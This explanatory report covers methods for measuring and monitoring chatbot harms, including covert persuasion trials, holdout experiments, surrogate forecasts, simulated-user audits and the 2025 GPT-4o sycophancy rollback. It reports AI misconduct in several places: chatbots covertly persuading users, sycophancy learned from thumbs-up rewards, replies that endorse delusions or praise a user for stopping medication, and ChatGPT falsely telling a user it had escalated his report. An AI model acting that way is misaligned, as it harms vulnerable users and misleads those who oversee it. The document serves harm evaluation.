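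During the trial, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that these effects would shift the vote on a hypothetical ballot by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

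One reason for the gap is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to make the economy come up more often. When it did raise the subject, it said less about it, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people to whom it mentioned basic income, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

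The harm to a population depends on how many people a behaviour reaches and how strongly it affects each of them. Conversations with paid participants measure only the strength of the effect, so an evaluator who finds a strong effect in the laboratory should also check the logs to see how often the situation arises.

The result doesn't settle whether covert persuasion is safe. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. An effect of 1 point could decide a close election, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Users in the covert group partly noticed the persuasion. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which gives a company some commercial reason not to try covert persuasion.

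Even these trials cover only weeks. In longer studies, people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of Character.AI users that reached 439 of the original 1,182 participants about a year later. If the loneliest users were the least likely to reply, the survey would understate the harm. Statistical corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The survey also couldn't randomise who used a companion. A company can avoid some of these problems by running a randomised experiment on its own product.

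### Keeping a group on the old version

Users in a long-term holdout just stay on the old version, so the group can be very large. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes research that used a Facebook holdout group to measure the effects of ads over nine years.

Google's search advertising team used related experiments to find out whether showing people more ads teaches them to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an ordinary A/B test for longer isn't enough. The two groups see different pages during the test, so any difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the page with the habits people have learned. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it changes with the seasons and with other updates to the site.

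The team's first solution was to show both groups the same page once the test had ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned over the previous months. But this gave no results until the end, so the team added a second comparison. Each day, it picked a new random group from people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. These people saw the same page as the long-term group but had no history with it, so the team could compare the two groups to track the habit day by day as it formed.

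People became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to give more weight to whether users are satisfied after they click. It also cut ads on smartphones by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. A short test might well have supported showing more ads, because the extra revenue comes before the loss of users' attention.

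A chatbot developer could copy this design by giving one group of users a more flattering version for three months, moving everyone to the same version, and then asking both groups about their friendships. But Google had a strong reason to act on its result because it loses money when users ignore advertisements, whereas a chatbot company may not lose any money if its users enjoy their friends less.

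#### How often the long-run answer differs

Experts at the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely switch between good and bad over time. They cited an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also thought published accounts exaggerate reversals, because reversals make better stories.

Effects do sometimes reverse over time, though, especially when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a version with fewer of the rules that push down low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

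This evidence covers activity, revenue and user retention, so it is only weak reassurance about harm. A change that makes users lonelier might raise activity in the first week and keep it high for years. The workshop's experts also point out that teams tend to stop experiments that are clearly going badly, which leaves little long-term data on bad changes.

Holdouts have other limits. The company keeps changing its product, so after a year the comparison covers dozens of changes at once. Maintaining an old version takes engineers' time. A holdout of users also doesn't measure effects on anyone else, and Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not capture the effects on advertisers.

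### Forecasting later harm from early signs

If a harm takes years, no team will wait for the result before it releases a product, so it has to rely on early measures as surrogate outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several of them. The team starts with older data that include both the early measures and the later outcome, and estimates how much the outcome changes with each early measure. It then runs a short experiment to see how the new version affects the early measures. In the simplest case, the forecast is:

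effect on later outcome = b₁ × effect on measure 1 + b₂ × effect on measure 2 + …

Each b comes from the older data, and each effect comes from the experiment.

The forecast is correct only under three conditions. First, the experiment must assign versions at random, or in a way that is as good as random once the team adjusts for differences between the groups. Second, the older data must be comparable, meaning that people with the same early results would have the same later outcomes in both datasets. Third, once the team knows someone's early measures and background, knowing which version they used must not help predict the later outcome. This condition, called surrogacy, means that the version must affect the outcome only through the early measures.

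Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. Using only the first six quarters of employment and earnings data, they estimated a long-term effect on employment close to the measured one. This case was favourable because early employment is a natural predictor of later employment. Satisfaction with a chatbot may be a much weaker predictor of well-being.

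#### How flattery can fool the forecast

Suppose a developer has old records of users' satisfaction with its chatbot and their well-being six months later, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.3 more points of well-being. The developer then tests a more flattering version, which raises satisfaction by 10 points, so the forecast is a rise in well-being of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

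But flattery also makes people's friends seem less understanding by comparison, which lowers well-being by 5 points over six months. Combined with the 3-point gain, the true effect is a fall of 2 points. Testing the new version on more users would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, because the error comes from leaving out the effect through friendships, not from chance.

The figures are invented, but Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which people rated the chatbot more highly and were less satisfied with other people. One remedy, based on their trial, is to measure satisfaction with friends as well. Suppose flattery lowers it by 10 points in the first few weeks, and each point is associated with 0.5 points of well-being in the old records. If the two kinds of satisfaction are unrelated in those records, the figure for satisfaction with the chatbot stays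 at 0.3, and the new forecast is 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, which is correct.

Statisticians call the original error the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the early measure must go with better outcomes. The new version must not lower the early measure. And among people with the same early result, those who had the new version must later do at least as well as those who had the old one. The flattering version meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a flattered user who gives the chatbot 80 out of 100 ends up 5 points worse off than an unflattered user who gives it the same score. The health-care algorithm failed a similar comparison of patients with equal scores.

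The paradox can also arise when nothing is missing from the path. Cheerful people may rate a chatbot highly and also do well later, even if the chatbot does nothing for them. Then the 0.3 is due to cheerfulness, and raising satisfaction would not improve anyone's life. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that randomising the versions doesn't prevent this, because the team has randomised who gets which version, not who is satisfied.

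Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with enough past experiments learn the link from those, rather than from records of how users happened to behave. They cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on such records sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong. A surrogate can also stop being predictive once a team optimizes for it. For example, if return visits on day seven once predicted that users would stay, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days and increase those visits without keeping any more users.

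Checking a surrogate requires at least a few long experiments. A developer that wants to forecast well-being could start with one six-month holdout, ask both groups about their lives at the end, and see which early measures would have predicted the result.

### Simulated users

For some harms, even a short experiment with real people is too dangerous to run first. Evaluators can instead have one language model play a vulnerable user while another scores the chatbot's replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining each of five conditions, including psychosis, mania and depression, with each of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a false belief or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total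 of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

Concerning replies were most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and became more common as conversations went on. A single-question test would have missed much of this. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Replies to simulated users without a mental-health condition were much less concerning. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of exchanges, and they agreed with the automated scorer slightly more than with one another, though neither level of agreement was high.

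These conversations can show which chatbot handles a crisis worse, but not how many real people come to harm. Unlike real patients, the simulated users had instructions to try to provoke unsafe replies, and each conversation stopped once they succeeded. *DelusionEval* (2026) makes the broader criticism that no earlier test for replies that encourage delusions used data from real users' conversations.

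Studies that compare simulated users with real ones have found other differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks an AI agent carries out for a user. The simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how often agents succeeded on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones, so a team can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

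Neither study was about mental health, but both give evaluators a reason to check simulated conversations against real ones. Tests with simulated users can also reveal dangerous replies but not their effects, such as a person losing touch with friends or stopping their medicine, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation.

### Recruiting the people most at risk

A team needs fewer people if it recruits from the group most likely to be harmed. Suppose all the users who stop taking their medicine are among the 5% with a serious mental illness. In that 5%, 100 in 10,000 stop with the old version and 200 in 10,000 with the new one. By the same formula, the developer needs about 2,350 people for each version instead of 47,000.

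The smaller test harms just as many people as the larger one. In each test, about 24 more people stop taking their medicine than would have with the old version, because statistical power depends mainly on the number of cases. However, doctors can monitor all 2,350 people in the smaller test, phone them every week and step in when something goes wrong. If they step in early, the team will have to count warning signs instead of completed harms. The smaller test also requires the developer to ask about people's health, and its results may not apply to users with no diagnosis.

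#### Is it right to expose anyone?

It is hard to defend giving people a version that a team already suspects is harmful in order to count the injuries. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Their participants were a cross-section of British adults, and using a warm chatbot for four weeks posed a modest risk to them. The same protections would not justify letting 24 people with psychosis stop their treatment.

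Defenders of such trials can reply that a release exposes far more people, with nobody watching over them. That is a good reason not to release an untested product to 800 million users, but it does little to justify the trial if the company could keep the old version or would release the new one whatever the trial found.

Getting informed consent may also make a trial understate the harm, because people who know that a chatbot may try to manipulate them will probably be more careful. Researchers can tell participants what kinds of risk are involved without saying which group they are in, and explain the study fully afterwards. An ordinary A/B test usually does neither, and agreeing to a company's terms of service is not informed consent to a suspected harm.

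When a version suspected of causing harm is already in use, the team can give a random group of users a safer version, such as one that flatters less, and leave everyone else as they are. Nobody then faces more risk than before, and the team can still compare the two groups to measure how much harm the current version does. The team can test a new version on simulated users first and drop it if it fails badly. Otherwise, the team can try it with a small group of people under supervision, with a written rule for stopping and someone outside the product team to apply it.

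### Which method suits which harm

| Harm | Method to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but quick, such as stopping a medicine within days | A/B test, with the size worked out from the formula | Records that miss cases or flag too many |
| Rare and concentrated in a known group | Simulated users, then a supervised trial with volunteers from that group | People at risk who have no diagnosis |
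| Common but slow, such as growing dependence | Randomised trial lasting weeks, with a group that doesn't use the system | People dropping out; amount of use that participants choose themselves |
| Small for each person but spread over millions | Long-term holdout | Other product changes during the same months |
| Dependent on a situation that may seldom arise, such as covert persuasion | Field trial in which people choose their own topics | Laboratory results that assume everyone is exposed |
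| Years away | Surrogate outcomes, checked against at least one long experiment | Effects that bypass the early measures |
| Too severe to wait for, such as suicide | Simulated users before release, then a halt after one confirmed case | Treating a clean simulated test as proof of safety |
| Harm to people who don't use the system | A trial that randomises claims, wards or towns instead of users | Effects that spread from one group to the other |

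Some methods for measuring rare harms need more users than a small company has. A start-up with 20,000 users can't reliably detect a rise from 5 to 10 cases per 10,000, however carefully it designs the test. It can still run simulated conversations, recruit a few dozen volunteers, and report what rate of harm it can't rule out. If none of its 20,000 users has come to harm, the true rate could still be 1.5 in 10,000. A customer with 10 million users of its own would want to know that.

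## Watching for harm after release

If somebody counts the cases, a customer with 10 million users can find harms in a month that a start-up with 20,000 users can't. Monitoring can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, because people find new uses for a system once they have it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone tracking the forum could have noticed the increase almost at once.

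Other harms develop over far more conversation than most tests include. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper *The Observer*, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who started using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time, and the subject had moved from websites and scratch cards to God and quantum mechanics. In April 2025 he was detained in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors now believe that his long use of the chatbot led to a psychotic episode. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that fixed tests of a model's output cannot detect harms that build up over months, even in principle. This is true of fixed tests, but trials that last several weeks can catch some of these harms earlier.

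However, companies that monitor real use find only the harms they look for. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it didn't see how common they were.

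### A sepsis alarm that hospitals had to check for themselves

The organisation that uses a system has to do some of the monitoring, because the developer's results come from its own data. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic, which makes the patient-record software in many US hospitals, built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

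Epic told hospitals that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

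At the alert level the hospital had chosen, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Such an alarm is mainly meant to find patients whom doctors have overlooked, and the model found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

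Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. They can't do that without checking its alarms against their own patients, so the objection also supports local checks.

A later study from Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), helps explain the gap. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Part of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data showing that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alert at that stage may be correct, but it gives the doctor little new information.

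Alerts from a weak model can still help if staff respond to them well. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic alerts for half the patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial covered 598 patients at one hospital, but it measured what happened to them, which an AUC doesn't.

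In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should help the model handle differences between hospitals, but it also means that two hospitals may be running different versions under the same name, so neither can rely on the other's validation.

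Hospitals can't assume the vendor is watching either. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

### From a harm hypothesis to a new test

The hospital that bought the summary tool already has its first signals to monitor, because each of its five harm hypotheses includes an observable sign. At least one signal should come from outside the system's logs. For the benefits office, this could be rent arrears. The team should also set a threshold for each signal in advance and name someone to investigate when a signal crosses it.

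The next step is to choose which cases to read. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often a harm occurs but contains few examples of it. A sample of risky cases contains more examples but exaggerates the rate. The hospital can use both if it weights the results. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 daily summaries are for patients who take ten or more medicines. Each week the team reads 100 summaries from this group, six of which omit a medicine, and 100 from everyone else, one of which does. The overall rate is:

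0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

Simply dividing the seven omissions by 200 summaries would have given 3.5%.

Two people should then review each suspected harm separately, using written definitions, and a third should settle disagreements. Companies with millions of cases can't review them all this way. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for problems across millions of conversations, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. Users complained explicitly about some of the problems the judges found, reacted to others only with a change of tone, and seemed not to notice others. An AI judge may miss the same problems the chatbot does, so people need to read a random sample of the conversations it passed as well as those it flagged.

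After confirming a harm, the team looks for its cause. It needs a record of the model version, the instructions, the input, the output and what the user did next. It can then rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. If 24 of 30 omitted medicines came from outside clinics, the hospital could add the clinics' medication lists to the input and see whether the omissions disappear. The errors in the cancer summaries came from a similar gap in the medication data. Rerunning a case can't establish what caused a person's illness, though. To find out whether a chatbot makes delusions more common, a company needs a comparison group, such as a long-term holdout.

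Finally, the team turns the harm into a pre-release test. It removes anything that could identify the patient, writes perhaps twenty variations on the case, and hides half of them from the developers. The team then runs the test on every later version. If a harm builds up over a long conversation, the test conversations have to be long too.

After cases of delusion became public, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher whose work *The Observer* reported, tested five chatbots on a conversation with a vulnerable user who became steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently supported the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation continued. All five now have successors, but the result shows that developers can reduce this kind of harm once they know about it.

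Tests should cover what is supposed to happen after the model recognises a problem. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report which found that a system meant to warn families had failed to do so. A test of the chatbot's replies alone could miss this failure. OpenAI says that changes to how ChatGPT uses context improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. To judge the remaining danger, an evaluator would also need to know how many replies are still unsafe and whether the warnings reach anyone.

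Official guidance describes similar steps in more general terms. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations plan how they will monitor a system, collect and assess feedback, let people appeal against its results, respond to incidents and take it out of service. It also recommends giving users and affected communities a way to report problems, and using those reports in evaluations. Some laws require monitoring, but neither the framework nor these laws specify how many summaries a hospital should read.

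### Estimating how many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Bauschard's *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* also quotes an estimate that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The share of messages is smaller because someone in a crisis also sends ordinary ones. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the same figure.

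OpenAI based these estimates on signs in conversations, not on diagnoses. According to the *Observer* investigation, the company has not disclosed how it defines or detects delusions associated with AI. Members of OpenAI's own expert council on well-being didn't know how it had arrived at the figure. OpenAI has since said that its estimates are uncertain and "may significantly change as we learn more".

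The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been psychotic or suicidal anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped a few. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

#### Why most alarms are false

Small errors in detection have a large effect when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose a company with these 800 million users has a detector that flags 90% of the users who show signs (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't (99% specificity).

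| | Users with signs | Users without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 8,498,400 |
| Not flagged | 56,000 | 791,445,600 | 791,501,600 |
| All users | 560,000 | 799,440,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only about 6 in every 100 flags are correct. Users without signs outnumber users with them by more than 1,400 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than there are users with signs. For half the flags to be correct, the company would need a specificity of about 99.94%.

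A second check would help. If it were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 85% of the users flagged by both checks would have signs, though the company would find only 81% of the people it was looking for. In practice the mistakes are probably related. For example, both checks could easily flag a novelist who asks for dialogue by a character in a manic episode.

The company could estimate the true rate by subtracting the false alarms it expects:

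share with signs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The detector flags 1.062% of users. If the company uses the true false alarm rate, 1%, the formula gives the correct answer, 0.07%. If it believes the rate is 0.95%, its estimate rises to about 1 million people, and if it believes the rate is 1.05%, the estimate falls to about 110,000. These accuracy figures are invented, and OpenAI's detector may be much better, but anyone who wants to use OpenAI's estimate should ask how often the detector raises false alarms and how the company checked.

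### Who reads the flagged conversations

At five minutes per flag, the company in the example would need about 17,700 full-time reviewers to keep up. In late 2026, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described OpenAI's team as a small group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who did such work, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

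In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says it sends conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts, when it detects that a user is planning to harm someone else. When a user expresses suicidal intent, it relies on ChatGPT, which is trained to suggest professional help, such as a crisis line. OpenAI told *The Observer* in April 2026 that it trains its models to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards support.

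This division makes sense because a model can respond within seconds, while a reviewer with a long queue may read the message days later. But a model that has helped a user build a delusion is a poor judge of whether the user needs help. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom it had convinced that the fate of the world depended on him. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. A company could use such flags to end a conversation, start a fresh one or switch to a more cautious model, without anyone having to read it.

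Reviewers may also identify a worrying user in time and still face a hard decision about whether to tell the police. UnHerd (2026) describes how OpenAI discussed reporting a user to Canadian police, decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, and banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have prevented this, but it would also have sent the police to many people who were writing fiction, joking or angry, because such people far outnumber would-be killers. To choose a threshold sensibly, a company needs to find out what happened in cases both above and below it, which is difficult once it has banned someone and can no longer see what they write.

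### Asking the public to report harm

A developer's monitoring depends on what the developer decides to look for. Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting, which would let anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience. An administrator collects reports about one particular system, looks for patterns across them over time, and commits to act if certain patterns appear. The administrator may be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or charity.

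The US reporting system for vaccines is the model for watching for harm after an AI system is released. Patients and doctors report illnesses that follow a vaccination. A single report establishes very little, because people also fall ill by coincidence, so health agencies investigate if an illness appears more often than usual. They did this with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination.

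Dai and colleagues also describe a hospital system that collects reports about software for writing notes of doctors' appointments. If the reports showed that the software makes mistakes when patients have to take medicines on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and tell the vendor without waiting for a serious injury.

People already report problems informally on social media. In April 2025, users complained that the new version of GPT-4o flattered them and encouraged some people to stop taking their medicine, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. But this problem affected almost everybody and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues point out that reports of a fault that harms a small group undramatically are unlikely to spread online.

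Incident databases have a similar bias because they rely heavily on news. The OECD entry *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026) arose from coverage of a journalism prize. The harm was real, but a count of such entries partly measures what newspapers published that week. Williams and Scurrell cite a rise from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 and call these figures severe underestimates. They may well be right about the total, but the increase is harder to interpret because AI use and press interest grew in the same period.

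#### What reports miss

People can report a harm only if they know that an AI system was involved. Claimants at the benefits office can see that a payment is late, but not that a model was involved. Even people who use an AI system themselves may not connect it to the harm. When Jim was ill, his family encouraged him to spend time on his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Months later he came across a news article about the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences. The group has collected 376 reports of psychiatric emergencies.

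The benefits office could tell claimants in each letter that a computer selected their claim and how to report a problem. It should also phone a random sample of claimants, because people who are ill, frightened of losing their benefits or unable to read the letter are unlikely to write in.

Reports also don't show how many people could have been harmed, so they can't establish a rate on their own. Suppose one chatbot has 300 reports and 600 million users, while another has 30 reports and 20 million users. The first has ten times as many reports, but the second has three times the rate. The companies may be the only ones who know their user numbers, and even those numbers don't show how many people were harmed and never reported it. A news story can also double the number of reports in a week without any change in the system. Reports can therefore help discover a new kind of harm, but they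 are a poor measure of how common it is. Once reports suggest a pattern, the developer can search for it in a random sample of its own logs.

People also need a reporting channel that works. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. It told him it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which was false. A company could prevent this with a visible reporting button and a reference number for each report.

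### How much should a company read?

People's conversations with an AI system can contain warnings that nobody else sees. NPR reported that a young woman, Rottenberg, had confided in ChatGPT before her death. Her mother learned of this months later, when Rottenberg's best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on her laptop.

Users' candour also makes it intrusive for a company to read their conversations. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. If users expect strangers to read what they write, some of those who most need help may say less, leaving the company fewer warnings to detect. In the detector example, sending every flag to a reviewer would expose the conversations of about 8 million people who showed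 no signs of crisis.

How much of its users' conversations a company has to read depends on what it wants to do. Reviewers can estimate how common a harm is from a modest sample of conversations with names removed. When a conversation is flagged, software can improve the chatbot's reply without a person reading the conversation. The company needs to know who someone is only if it wants to contact them or call for help on their behalf, which is also when a mistake does the most damage. The case for human review is therefore strongest when the danger is immediate and the reviewer can do something about it.

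Anthropic's system Clio, which Dai and colleagues describe, helps a company look for new problems without having staff read as many conversations. It groups similar conversations and uses Claude to label the groups. A reviewer might notice from the labels that more users are asking about stopping their medicine, and then read a few dozen conversations instead of thousands. A rare harm may not form its own group, and software still processes everyone's conversations. The company should tell users that both software and staff may read their conversations, limit which staff can open them, and keep those reviewed for safety away from staff who are trying to increase use of the product.

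## Letting harm findings delay or stop a release

Finding a harm before release protects people only if the finding can change the decision to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that some of its testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days. Amsterdam spent years building a model to screen welfare applications, tried it on real applicants, and abandoned it because the city could not show that the model treated people fairly.

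### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

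OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings, so the company was partly testing the model on what it had trained the model to get. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would improve its results on such a test.

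Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them too readily), so the testers had no figure to weigh against the model's good ratings. The company relied on the ratings and released the model, and has since said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies they reported, including one that praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

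The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year's updates. Its investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted, adds to the company's account and partly conflicts with it.

| | OpenAI's account | The *New York Times* investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why this version won | Good offline results, and users in the A/B test liked it | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees |
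| What the testers noticed | A change in tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Over-the-top validation of users; the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel about sycophancy, according to three employees |
| Tests for sycophancy | None among the release tests, though research on related problems was under way | OpenAI was working on one; its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022 |
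| What replaced the update | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | A version from late March that was also too flattering |

OpenAI is most convincing where it admits mistakes, such as the missing test, because a company has little reason to invent them. It says less about its motives. The investigation, which relies partly on anonymous staff, shows that the winning version brought people back more often, but not how much this mattered to whoever approved the release. The two descriptions of the testers can both be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. In July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed as open questions who had authorised the update and what threshold it had to meet.

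The March version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored matters more for downstream harm than the April update it withdrew. Users had complained about the April update, whose flattery was easier to notice. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March version was one of them. According to the investigation, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for about four days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

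In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In August 2025, it added in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also tracks whether they return.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to the *Times*. Nothing in the investigation shows that OpenAI weakened a safety test to meet the goal. But the rejected version had done well on daily return visits, so anyone working towards the target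 had a reason to prefer a model like it. OpenAI's study with MIT had also found that the heaviest users fared worst.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

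Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The magazine's article, available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its results, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and left out gender, nationality and age.

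It also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
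| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

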